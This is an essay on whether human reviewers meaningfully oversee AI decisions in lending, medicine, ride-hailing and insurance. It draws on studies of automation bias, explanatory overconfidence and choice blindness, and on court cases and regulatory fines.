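Asking reviewers whether they understand the system would be much easier, but their answers might be unreliable. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed why in 2002, in experiments that *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes in detail. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each of four items works, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

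Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or film plots. Later researchers used two of the original studies to estimate its size at about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Others have found it in children, experts and people's understanding of government policies. According to research that Gaviria and Corredor cite, graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field, but not everyday ones. The lender's reviewer may therefore be most overconfident about credit.

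People seem to have the same illusion about AI. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research in which people consistently rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 37% of the people with the least accurate overlay agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group barely did better than guessing and none of them predicted more than 15 of the 20 graphs correctly. Self-ratings corresponded to ability only when the overlay was fully accurate, and reviewers usually cannot tell how accurate an explanation is.

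Confidence is no better a guide to whether someone has checked a system's work properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't make the one check that would have exposed the fault. A deployer could truthfully report that these people were active, careful and confident. Self-reports are more useful when reviewers admit they don't understand a system, since they have little reason to lie about that.

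### Understanding a system and catching its mistakes

Someone can pass both prediction tests and still miss errors. The lender's reviewer might correctly predict that the system will refuse the nurse, and even that £6,000 more in recorded income would change the result, without ever noticing the second salary. The lender can test for this more directly by placing a case it knows to be wrong, called a seeded error, among the real ones.

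Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this difference, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple statistical model. Some participants saw the model's formula, including how much it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the resulting price. The formula used either two features of the flat or eight. As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's estimates.

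The researchers then showed everyone an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to the model's price than people who could not, even though seeing the formula should have made the problem easier to spot. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which 750 people estimated prices scaled down to typical American levels.

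The formula probably distracted people from the flat. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. A regulator who wants the lender's reviewer to catch mistakes might therefore do better to require a warning that an applicant has two employers than a display of the scoring formula. The participants were members of the public, and professionals might cope better with the extra information.

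Researchers have since tested explanations in ordinary language, which are easier to read than a formula. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that these explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice, from 69.9% of the time without an explanation to 74.6% with one. But the explanations did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice. People rejected 37.7% of it with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

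*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit in a trial with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone, while others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which were a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of its reasoning. Radiologists who received the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

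Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such explanations help doctors identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures for wrong advice offer little support for this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with the step-by-step account and 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. With the list of five, they followed the top suggestion 80% of the time. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. When the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step account no longer made a significant difference, although this restriction also removed cases where the account might have helped. Explanations may therefore have improved the radiologists' decisions without improving their ability to catch mistakes.

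Other recent results are mixed, and much depends on the form of the explanation:

- Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. Explanations that showed which features mattered did not make people more accurate than other kinds of AI help. Counterfactual explanations, which show what change would have reversed the recommendation, did improve accuracy, even though people found them harder to understand.
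- *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tests AI help for people who report illegal content online and must choose the legal provision it breaks. Wrong suggestions did the most damage when they were near misses. An "evaluative" format, a design meant to help people weigh the options instead of defending one answer, reduced the overall damage. It did not stop people from reporting too much content when the AI's suggestion was too broad.
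- *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tests a clearer display of an AI agent's assumptions and task requirements. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.
- *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses data from expert dermatologists, who did no better with explained advice than with unexplained advice. Combining independent human and AI judgements raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

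The reviewer's own knowledge may matter more than the explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a dermatology experiment in which explanations written by a language model increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. But expertise gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI and was sometimes deliberately wrong. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

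### The heart-sound experiment

In most of these studies, the system's error rate stays the same. A real system may get worse after a software fault or a change in the people it assesses, and what a reviewer learned in training about its limits is then no longer true. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a decline.

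The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heartbeats as normal or abnormal. They describe all the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants an extra clue that something was wrong.

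The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. A reviewer with an independent view should be harder to sway, an idea Green also considers promising. But the procedure did not help, and in the last block participants who classified first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first.

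The participants' initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, so they had not become worse at listening to hearts. But their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, and in the later blocks they did worse after seeing its recommendation than before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine. If so, these participants understood many of the cases well enough, but their mistaken view of the system's limits undid the benefit of that understanding.

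The last block also gives a rough catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject. The AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a correct answer meant rejecting its advice. Participants did this 58% of the time. A system that is wrong every time is unrealistic, and the mismatched pictures may have confused participants as well as warned them. They also had no access to the patient or other tests, but they worked in a quiet room and could replay each recording as often as they liked, which many busy clinics would not allow.

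Forming a view first may still work elsewhere. In one of the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who estimated prices before they saw the model were better at correcting its mistakes than people in the earlier experiments who saw its formula from the start. They could notice obvious oddities, such as three bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat, whereas a faint heart murmur is easy to doubt. A lender's reviewer who has seen two payslips is perhaps closer to the person pricing a flat. But a deployer should test the method on its own reviewers before relying on it, and should give someone else the job of watching for a decline. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers can monitor results across many patients, which a doctor with one patient cannot do.

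### Systems beyond human comprehension

A more basic objection is that requiring a reviewer to understand how an AI system reached its output would ban some of the most useful systems, which may be valuable because they find patterns that no person can follow. The law could accept a simplified account instead, but the reviewer may then not understand the output, because the usual methods for explaining a complex model only approximate it and can disagree with each other. This objection is separate from the one that the AI may be more accurate than its reviewer.

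The objection is strongest against a rule that the reviewer must understand the output. It is much weaker against a rule that the reviewer must understand the facts of the case, since the reviewer can learn that the nurse has two salaries no matter how complicated the system is. But it raises a good question about whether people can ever be justified in relying on an output they do not understand.

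In November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof, found by AI, of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture says that any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron are connected by a path along its edges whose number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026) that the disproof passed Lean, a program that checks proofs.

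Lean accepts only proofs written in a formal language in which each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier steps by fixed rules. A small core program checks every step in the same way, whether a person or an AI found the proof and however persuasive it sounds. A mathematician can therefore be confident that the conjecture is false without following the argument or knowing anything about how the AI found it.

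The mathematician still has to understand the theorem that Lean has checked, including its definitions, but no longer has to understand the proof. If the formal definition of a polyhedron were wrong, the program might correctly verify a theorem about something else. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually far easier than following a long proof.

Reliance is justified here because the checker tests each proof individually, works independently of the AI that wrote the proof, and applies a standard that people can state exactly. Few decisions about people can be checked this way.

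**Loans.** If the lender's criteria are exact, an ordinary program could check the AI's decisions by comparing each applicant's income and debts with the minimum requirements. Unlike Lean, the program would depend on facts about the world. It would catch the mistaken refusal of the nurse's application if it had the correct income, but it would approve the refusal if it used the same wrong figure as the AI. Checking is harder if the AI predicts who will repay, because no rule determines the right answer in advance. The lender also doesn't find out later whether a refusal was right, since rejected applicants never have the chance to repay.

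Some medical diagnoses can be checked well with a test such as a biopsy, but the test may be slow, invasive or unavailable. There may also be too much data for a doctor to review. According to the 2024 review *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms for the Clinical Diagnosis*, a doctor can quickly verify an AI diagnosis based on one or two days of heart recordings, but not one based on weeks or months. The legal scholar Nicholson Price therefore suggests evaluating medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians and having experts audit random samples once it is in use, as reported in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

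Audits are useful, but unlike a proof checker, they verify only a sample of the results. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen diagnoses and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Among 10,000 patients, there could still be almost 100 wrong diagnoses, and the experts would not know which ones. The audit would also be weak evidence of next month's error rate if the system had started to deteriorate like the one in the heart-sound experiment.

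In military targeting, a program can check whether a proposed target is on a list of protected sites, but it cannot check in the same way whether a person is a fighter, because that depends on intelligence that may be mistaken. The laws of war also forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody has a formal definition of "excessive" that a program could apply. A system that performs well in exercises may not do so in a new conflict, where an enemy is trying to deceive it.

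If a program could prove that each refusal met the lender's criteria, the lender would have excellent grounds to rely on the AI, but whoever wrote the criteria would be in control, not the lender's reviewer. Without such a program, the lender needs someone who knows the facts of each case and someone who keeps track of the system's limits. A rule that requires understanding should specify both roles and how the lender must test the people in them.

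## Requiring that a human can explain the decision

A rule could also require that the reviewer be able to explain each decision. This looks easier to enforce than requiring the reviewer to understand it, because anyone can read an explanation. But "explain the decision" has at least three meanings.

Suppose the lender refuses a loan to a self-employed decorator. The system recommended refusal because the decorator had moved house three times in two years, which it had linked to missed payments in past data. The reviewer approved the refusal because the system is usually right and there were 100 files left that day. The decorator earns £27,000, which is below the lender's minimum of £30,000. The lender could therefore give three explanations, all of them true:

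- A *system explanation* describes how the system reached its output, which here means the changes of address.
- The reviewer's *actual reasons* are whatever led the reviewer to act, which here means trust in the system and a shortage of time.
- A *justification* gives reasons that would support the result whoever reached it, which here means the decorator's income.

Only the actual reasons for the refusal show whether the reviewer exercised any control. But if a law requires only that the reviewer be able to explain the refusal, a justification satisfies it. When the decorator complains, the reviewer can open the file for the first time, compare the income with the minimum and give a clear, accurate answer. A colleague who had never heard of the decorator could do the same.

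A justification can still protect an applicant, even if it is not evidence of what the reviewer did. If the lender tells the nurse with two jobs that an income of £24,000 is too low, the nurse knows exactly what to dispute. Kerry Thornhill recommends case-specific reasons for Colorado's draft rules for this purpose in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. It also distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from an institution's reasons for acting on it.

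### Explaining the procedure actually applied

The EU Court of Justice, which had earlier ruled on SCHUFA's credit scores, decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) what a system explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her a poor risk. The agency later gave CK a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. But that score showed very good credit, so the explanation contradicted the refusal.

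A court in Vienna asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, and the value the agency had given her for each factor. The agency would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough. A national court might accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual prediction that researchers use to test understanding. If the Viennese court confirmed that the score the agency gave CK differed from the profile that led to the refusal,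 the agency also had to explain the difference.

The words "actually applied" exclude a mere justification. The lender could not meet this standard by citing the decorator's income if the system had relied on changes of address. An inspector can also check a system explanation by having the lender rerun the decorator's application with a single address to see whether the recommendation changes. Companies cannot block such a check just by invoking trade secrets. According to the Court of Justice's press release on its ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), they must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

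But this duty falls on the company, and it covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender could meet it without a reviewer, using software that accurately explains the system. If a reviewer really makes the decision, the duty may not apply, even though the applicant has more reason to want the reviewer's actual reasons.

### The Morgan cases

American courts faced the problem of actual reasons in a long dispute over the fees of agents who sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, capped those fees. The agents complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could collect and summarise the evidence, but the person who made the decision had to consider it.

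When the case returned to the lower court, Wallace testified that he had dipped into the bulky record, read the agents' written arguments and discussed the proposed findings with officials. He described the order as his own independent reaction to his staff's findings. Many people who review an AI system's recommendations could say the same. The Supreme Court never decided whether Wallace's review was enough. Instead, it set the order aside in 1938 because the agents had not had a fair chance to answer the government's case.

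Wallace made a new order, and the agents' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had reached it. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that this questioning should not have happened. Courts do not question judges about how they reached a judgment, and the Court held that courts should show the same respect to an official in Wallace's position.

Together, the rulings require officials to consider the evidence but usually prevent their opponents from questioning them about whether they did. Later cases allow questions if there is strong evidence of bad faith, or if the official left no adequate record of the reasons. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts also judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time and ignore better ones that its lawyers think of later. But an official can just as easily write a justification on the day of the decision.

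Courts sometimes find that an official's stated reason was not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he had added a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had then looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived. The documents were especially important because the Court had earlier blocked lawyers from questioning the Secretary.

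A law that requires an official's actual reasons therefore needs evidence that exists before anyone sues, such as notes, drafts and logs of which files the official opened. Homeowners' lawyers exposed robo-signing partly by questioning Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC under oath. If Stephan had been a federal official making decisions, a court might well have relied on the signed papers instead. But the Morgan rulings restrict only courtroom questioning, so a law could still require managers or inspectors to question reviewers routinely.

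### The duty to inquire

English courts also test what an official did to find out the facts. This test comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester, reported in 1977. The Education Secretary had ordered the newly elected council, which wanted to keep its grammar schools, to carry out a plan for comprehensive schools. To keep the grammar schools, the council would have had to select pupils quickly, and teachers were threatening not to help. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

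Huq argues that this duty covers officials who act on AI advice. Since February 2026, British law has required particular safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but these do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influences the result. In Huq's view, an official who relies heavily on a recommendation should check the facts of the case and also find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly warns councils that cannot explain where important inputs came from or how good they are.

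This approach avoids much of the difficulty in the Morgan cases. A housing applicant could ask which test results the council had obtained before relying on the system, without asking what the housing officer was thinking. Inquiries also tend to produce emails and reports.

But the duty is not very demanding. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have believed that it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient for AI. Huq thinks it can adapt, because a system's reliability may become central to whether a decision is rational. Huq's reading seems sensible, but a council could still commission one good report on the system and then approve a thousand of the system's recommendations without reading them. The duty also binds only public authorities, so it would not help the lender's applicants.

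### Choice blindness

Even if a court or manager can question a reviewer, the reviewer's honest answer may be wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph instead.

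Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 rounds, or 13%. Including swaps they reported afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. In most of the other rounds, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between those explanations and the ones for real choices. Some reasons could apply only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman.

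A similar trick worked with moral opinions, which people may care about more than choosing between strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people how far they agreed with 12 statements on matters such as government surveillance of email. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had chosen an extreme end of the scale.

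This effect is called *choice blindness*, but some participants may have noticed the swaps and kept quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 people on a computer, with eight swapped pictures each. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. The total rose to 92% after the researchers revealed the trick and asked which pictures were wrong. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned, which suggests surprise. In a second experiment, which used faces, the total was 72%.

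Ten people in the first experiment mentioned none of the swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people know their own choices better than earlier studies suggested. This seriously challenges the original interpretation, but it should do little to reassure a regulator, because someone who has forgotten a choice and someone who knows they never made it can both explain it fluently if the situation seems to call for an explanation.

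A rule that treats an explanation as proof of control rests on the assumption that reviewers would struggle to explain decisions they did not really make. The experiments undermine that assumption. If reviewers explain files they have not read almost as well as files they have, a good explanation is weak evidence that the reviewer read the file.

Suppose half of the lender's refusals receive a real review, and reviewers can give a good explanation for 95% of the reviewed refusals and 85% of the rest. A good explanation then raises the probability that a refusal was really reviewed from 50% to only about 53%. A bad explanation is more informative, since it lowers the probability to 25%. Punishing reviewers for lying would not help much, because some would believe their own false explanations.

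A loan reviewer with a file and written criteria may remember the real reasons for a decision better than someone who chose between faces. But the criteria also list acceptable reasons, which could make it easier to give a false explanation.

### Machine-written rationales

Requiring written reasons used to have the useful side effect of slowing reviewers down and usually making them open the file to find something to write. At five minutes each, explanations for 1,000 refusals would take more than 83 hours. A language model can now draft all 1,000 quickly and cheaply, including each applicant's employer, income and debts, and the reviewer can sign the drafts as easily as the refusals themselves.

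Inspectors also lose a way to spot unreviewed decisions. The same vague sentence in hundreds of letters suggests that nobody looked at the files, but a language model can easily vary the wording and add details. If every refusal comes with a good rationale, whether or not anyone reviewed it, the rationale is no evidence of review. In the example above, the probability would stay at 50%.

People can easily mistake these rationales for system explanations. If the lender gives a language model the decorator's file and asks it to explain the refusal, the model will probably cite the low income, even though the scoring system relied on changes of address. The model has no information about how the scoring system reached its recommendation unless the lender supplies it. A simple check is to ask the model for a rationale for the opposite decision in a sample of borderline cases. If the two rationales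 are equally convincing, neither is much evidence of why the lender decided as it did.

A machine-written letter may still be clearer than one written by a tired employee, and the nurse could use it to spot the missing salary. The lender might reasonably use such letters to inform applicants and look for evidence about its reviewers elsewhere.

### A video from every author

Theoretical computer scientists face a similar problem with research papers. STOC, one of their leading conferences, will use experimental rules for its June 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. People who write papers this way probably couldn't explain their results well or answer questions about them. STOC therefore requires a video in which an author explains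 the paper.

Huiberts (2026) notes in *The STOC Video* that STOC has asked authors for videos since 2020, at first because of COVID. The video now also serves as evidence of what authors understand. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author who is speaking. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk but must present it themselves. If they submit no video, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn. Programme committee members and the outside experts who help them need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. According to STOC's call for papers, the written paper remains the main object of review.

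An author who submits AI-written work is in much the same position as a reviewer who signs an AI system's decision. The video is harder to fake than a signature because it takes at least 20 minutes, and an expert may notice when a speaker lingers on trivial steps and hurries past the difficult one. But an author can read an AI-written script and record it repeatedly until it sounds natural. The committee was concerned that authors could not answer questions, and a recording does not test whether they can. The audience in Atlanta will be able to ask questions, but only four months after the committee announces its decisions.

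The number of papers may be one reason for using recordings. The previous two STOC conferences each received about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 contains 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last almost 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if one person watched each video. Fifteen minutes of live questions per paper would take about 416 hours, plus time for preparation and scheduling. Live questioning seems feasible, especially if the committee used it only for papers it was inclined to accept.

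### Live, unaided questioning

Someone who writes or records an explanation chooses what to include. In a live conversation, the questioner can ask about what is missing and follow up on vague answers. But a live setting is not enough, since participants in the choice-blindness experiments also gave their explanations in person and without help. If a manager asks only "why did you refuse this applicant?", the reviewer may justify the decision rather than explain how it was made.

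It is better to ask questions whose answers the manager can check and the reviewer could not get from the recommendation, such as how many employers appear on the nurse's payslips or what in the decorator's file counted in favour of approval. A reviewer who read the files has a good chance of answering, while one who read only the system's summary would have to guess. The reviewer should answer without using a language model, which is easier to ensure in person than on a video call.

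An honest reviewer who handles 200 files a day may not remember the decorator's application the next morning. If the manager hands over the file, the reviewer can work out a new justification on the spot. That would show that the reviewer can assess an application, but not that they assessed this one before refusing it. The manager should therefore ask the questions soon after the sign-off, and without warning.

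The manager does not need to ask about every case. Suppose the manager picks ten of the week's 1,000 refusals at random, and the questions always reveal whether the reviewer read the file. If the reviewer left 200 files unread, the chance that the manager would pick none of them is about 11%. At five minutes each, the conversations would take less than an hour. In practice, questions would be less reliable, so one bad answer should lead to more questions, not immediate discipline.

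The lender could also adapt the choice-blindness experiment by showing reviewers some of their recent decisions with the results reversed. If a reviewer confidently defends a refusal they had overturned, that shows their explanations prove little. The findings of Grassi and colleagues suggest that the lender should warn reviewers about the reversals and invite them to object, because otherwise reviewers may notice a reversal but assume they are meant to play along.

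Questioning can also underrate good reviewers, because they may know more than they can explain, as perhaps some people in the line-graph experiment did. An experienced loan officer may sense that a payslip is forged before they can say why, and a mathematician may understand a proof but present it badly because they are nervous or speaking a second language. If the lender judged its reviewers on eloquence, it could lose the officer who catches forgeries and keep one who talks well about files they have barely read.

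## Requiring that a human can reverse the decision

A rule that the reviewer must be able to reverse the decision allows for judgements the reviewer cannot explain. For example, a loan officer may sense that a payslip is forged without being able to say why. The officer would do badly under questioning but could still stop the loan. The rule also seems easier to check than one requiring the reviewer to understand the decision, because an inspector can pick a refusal and watch the reviewer reverse it.

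The phrase "can reverse" combines five conditions, any one of which can fail while the others hold. The reviewer needs the legal power to change the decision, a technical means of changing it, and enough time and information to know when to do so. Someone must still be able to undo the decision's effects. The organisation must also be able to carry on without the system, or nobody will dare to switch it off.

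### How each condition can fail

Suppose the lender's software lets the reviewer turn any refusal into an approval, but the lender's own rules reserve that decision for a credit committee. The reviewer has the file, the time and the technical means to reverse a refusal, and lacks only the legal power to do so.

At another lender, the policy gives the reviewer the final decision, but the supplier built a screen with only one button, marked "confirm". An inspector who only read the policy would miss this problem, which a demonstration would reveal within a minute.

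A veto window is too short if it closes before the reviewer can read the files. If the lender holds each batch of 40 refusals for an hour, and a proper review takes 12 minutes, the reviewer can check five before the other 35 are sent out unreviewed. A longer window would fix that, but it would not help a reviewer who has no access to the applicants' payslips.

A reversal can also come too late. For example, an insurer might refuse to pay for an 80-year-old woman with a broken hip to stay in a rehabilitation clinic. Three weeks later, a doctor at the insurer reads the file and overturns the refusal, but by then the woman has gone home without treatment and can no longer walk unaided. The insurer can still pay for a stay, but she has missed the weeks in which treatment would have done the most good.

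The last condition concerns the whole system, not a single case. Consider a benefits office that receives 3,000 claims a week and has kept only six caseworkers since it began using AI. At half an hour per claim, they could decide 480 a week by hand. The director has the authority to turn the system off, knows how, has seen that it is making mistakes, and could correct each one afterwards. But turning it off would leave about 2,500 more people waiting every week, so the director leaves it on.

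Legislators usually focus on the legal power and technical means to reverse a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers both. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to trained staff with sufficient authority. Neither article requires the benefits office to keep enough caseworkers to work without the system.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

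A group of British drivers and one Portuguese driver brought three linked cases in Amsterdam against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Uber had accused some drivers of fraud and closed their accounts, which ended their income from the app. According to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that Uber described the decisions as final, with no possibility of reactivation.

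Uber argued that humans had made the decisions. It said that members of its Risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after its software flagged possible fraud. A lower court accepted this, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on this point on 4 April 2023, according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

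The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków team contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then based its decision on the conversation. The team presumably had the legal power and the software to clear a driver, but it seems to have lacked information that only the driver could supply. For example, a driver who cancels several trips because the passengers are drunk may look much like one who is cheating the app in the data.

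Uber lost this point for lack of proof, so the ruling does not establish that nobody in Kraków read the files. But it sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company relying on human involvement. It should be able to produce cases in which a human changed the outcome, and a team that does clear drivers will have many such cases.

The Ola case concerned smaller decisions, such as automatic deductions from drivers' earnings. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that to his knowledge it was the first case in which a court found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. That finding entitled the drivers to the article's safeguards, including human intervention.

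Winning in court did not bring quick reversals. The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give drivers the personal data behind its decisions so they could check its accuracy, and rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified a complete refusal. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained the dismissals of two drivers. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by ADCU, the drivers' union. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes a separate case in April 2021, in which the court told Uber to restore several drivers' accounts within a week. That order carries less weight as a precedent because Uber did not appear to argue its side.

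In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers, following a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The fine covers temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, and Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Uber says that people now take part in the decisions and that drivers can challenge them, as Hennis (2026) notes in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*.

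Uber could reverse a temporary block in seconds by restoring the driver's account. The regulator still found that the blocks affect drivers significantly, because drivers cannot earn from the app while a block lasts. Restoring the account does not repay that lost income. When a decision causes harm immediately, a human has to review it before it takes effect, or the deployer has to compensate people afterwards.

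### When the affected person has to ask

Under many rules, a human reconsiders a decision only if the person it affects appeals. There is unusually good data on such appeals from Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare. Medicare is the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Medicare Advantage insurers often require doctors to get their approval before treating a patient, which is called prior authorisation.

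Insurers ruled on 52.8 million such requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. That comes to about 470,000 appeals, 380,000 reversals and 3.6 million denials that nobody challenged. The figures cover every denial, whether or not the insurer used AI, so they are evidence about appeals in general rather than about algorithms.

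The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than four in five. Appeals would have overturned another 2.9 million if the unchallenged denials were just like the challenged ones, but far fewer if people appealed only when they had a strong case. KFF also points out that some of the original requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, so the insurer may have been right to refuse them on the information it had.

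Still, a low appeal rate does not always come with a high success rate. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of first-level appeals. Traditional Medicare requires prior authorisation for a much narrower range of services, which may explain part of the difference.

The figures show that the insurers had the power and the means to reverse hundreds of thousands of denials, and did so when someone appealed. The appeals process did not require them to review the 88.5% of denials that nobody appealed. People who are very ill, who believe the denial is final, or whose doctor has no time for the paperwork are probably less likely to appeal, and they may need the treatment most.

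A low appeal rate also gives an insurer less reason to get the first decision right. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 treatments worth $2,000 each. If 11.5% of the patients appeal and all of them win, the insurer pays for 115 treatments and keeps $1.77 million that it owed. At the 5% appeal rate Cigna expected for its automated denials, the insurer would keep $1.9 million.

A regulator could require insurers to have an independent reviewer re-examine a random sample of unchallenged denials. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points, and the insurer could then look for cases similar to the wrong ones. Reversal would then depend less on the patient's persistence.

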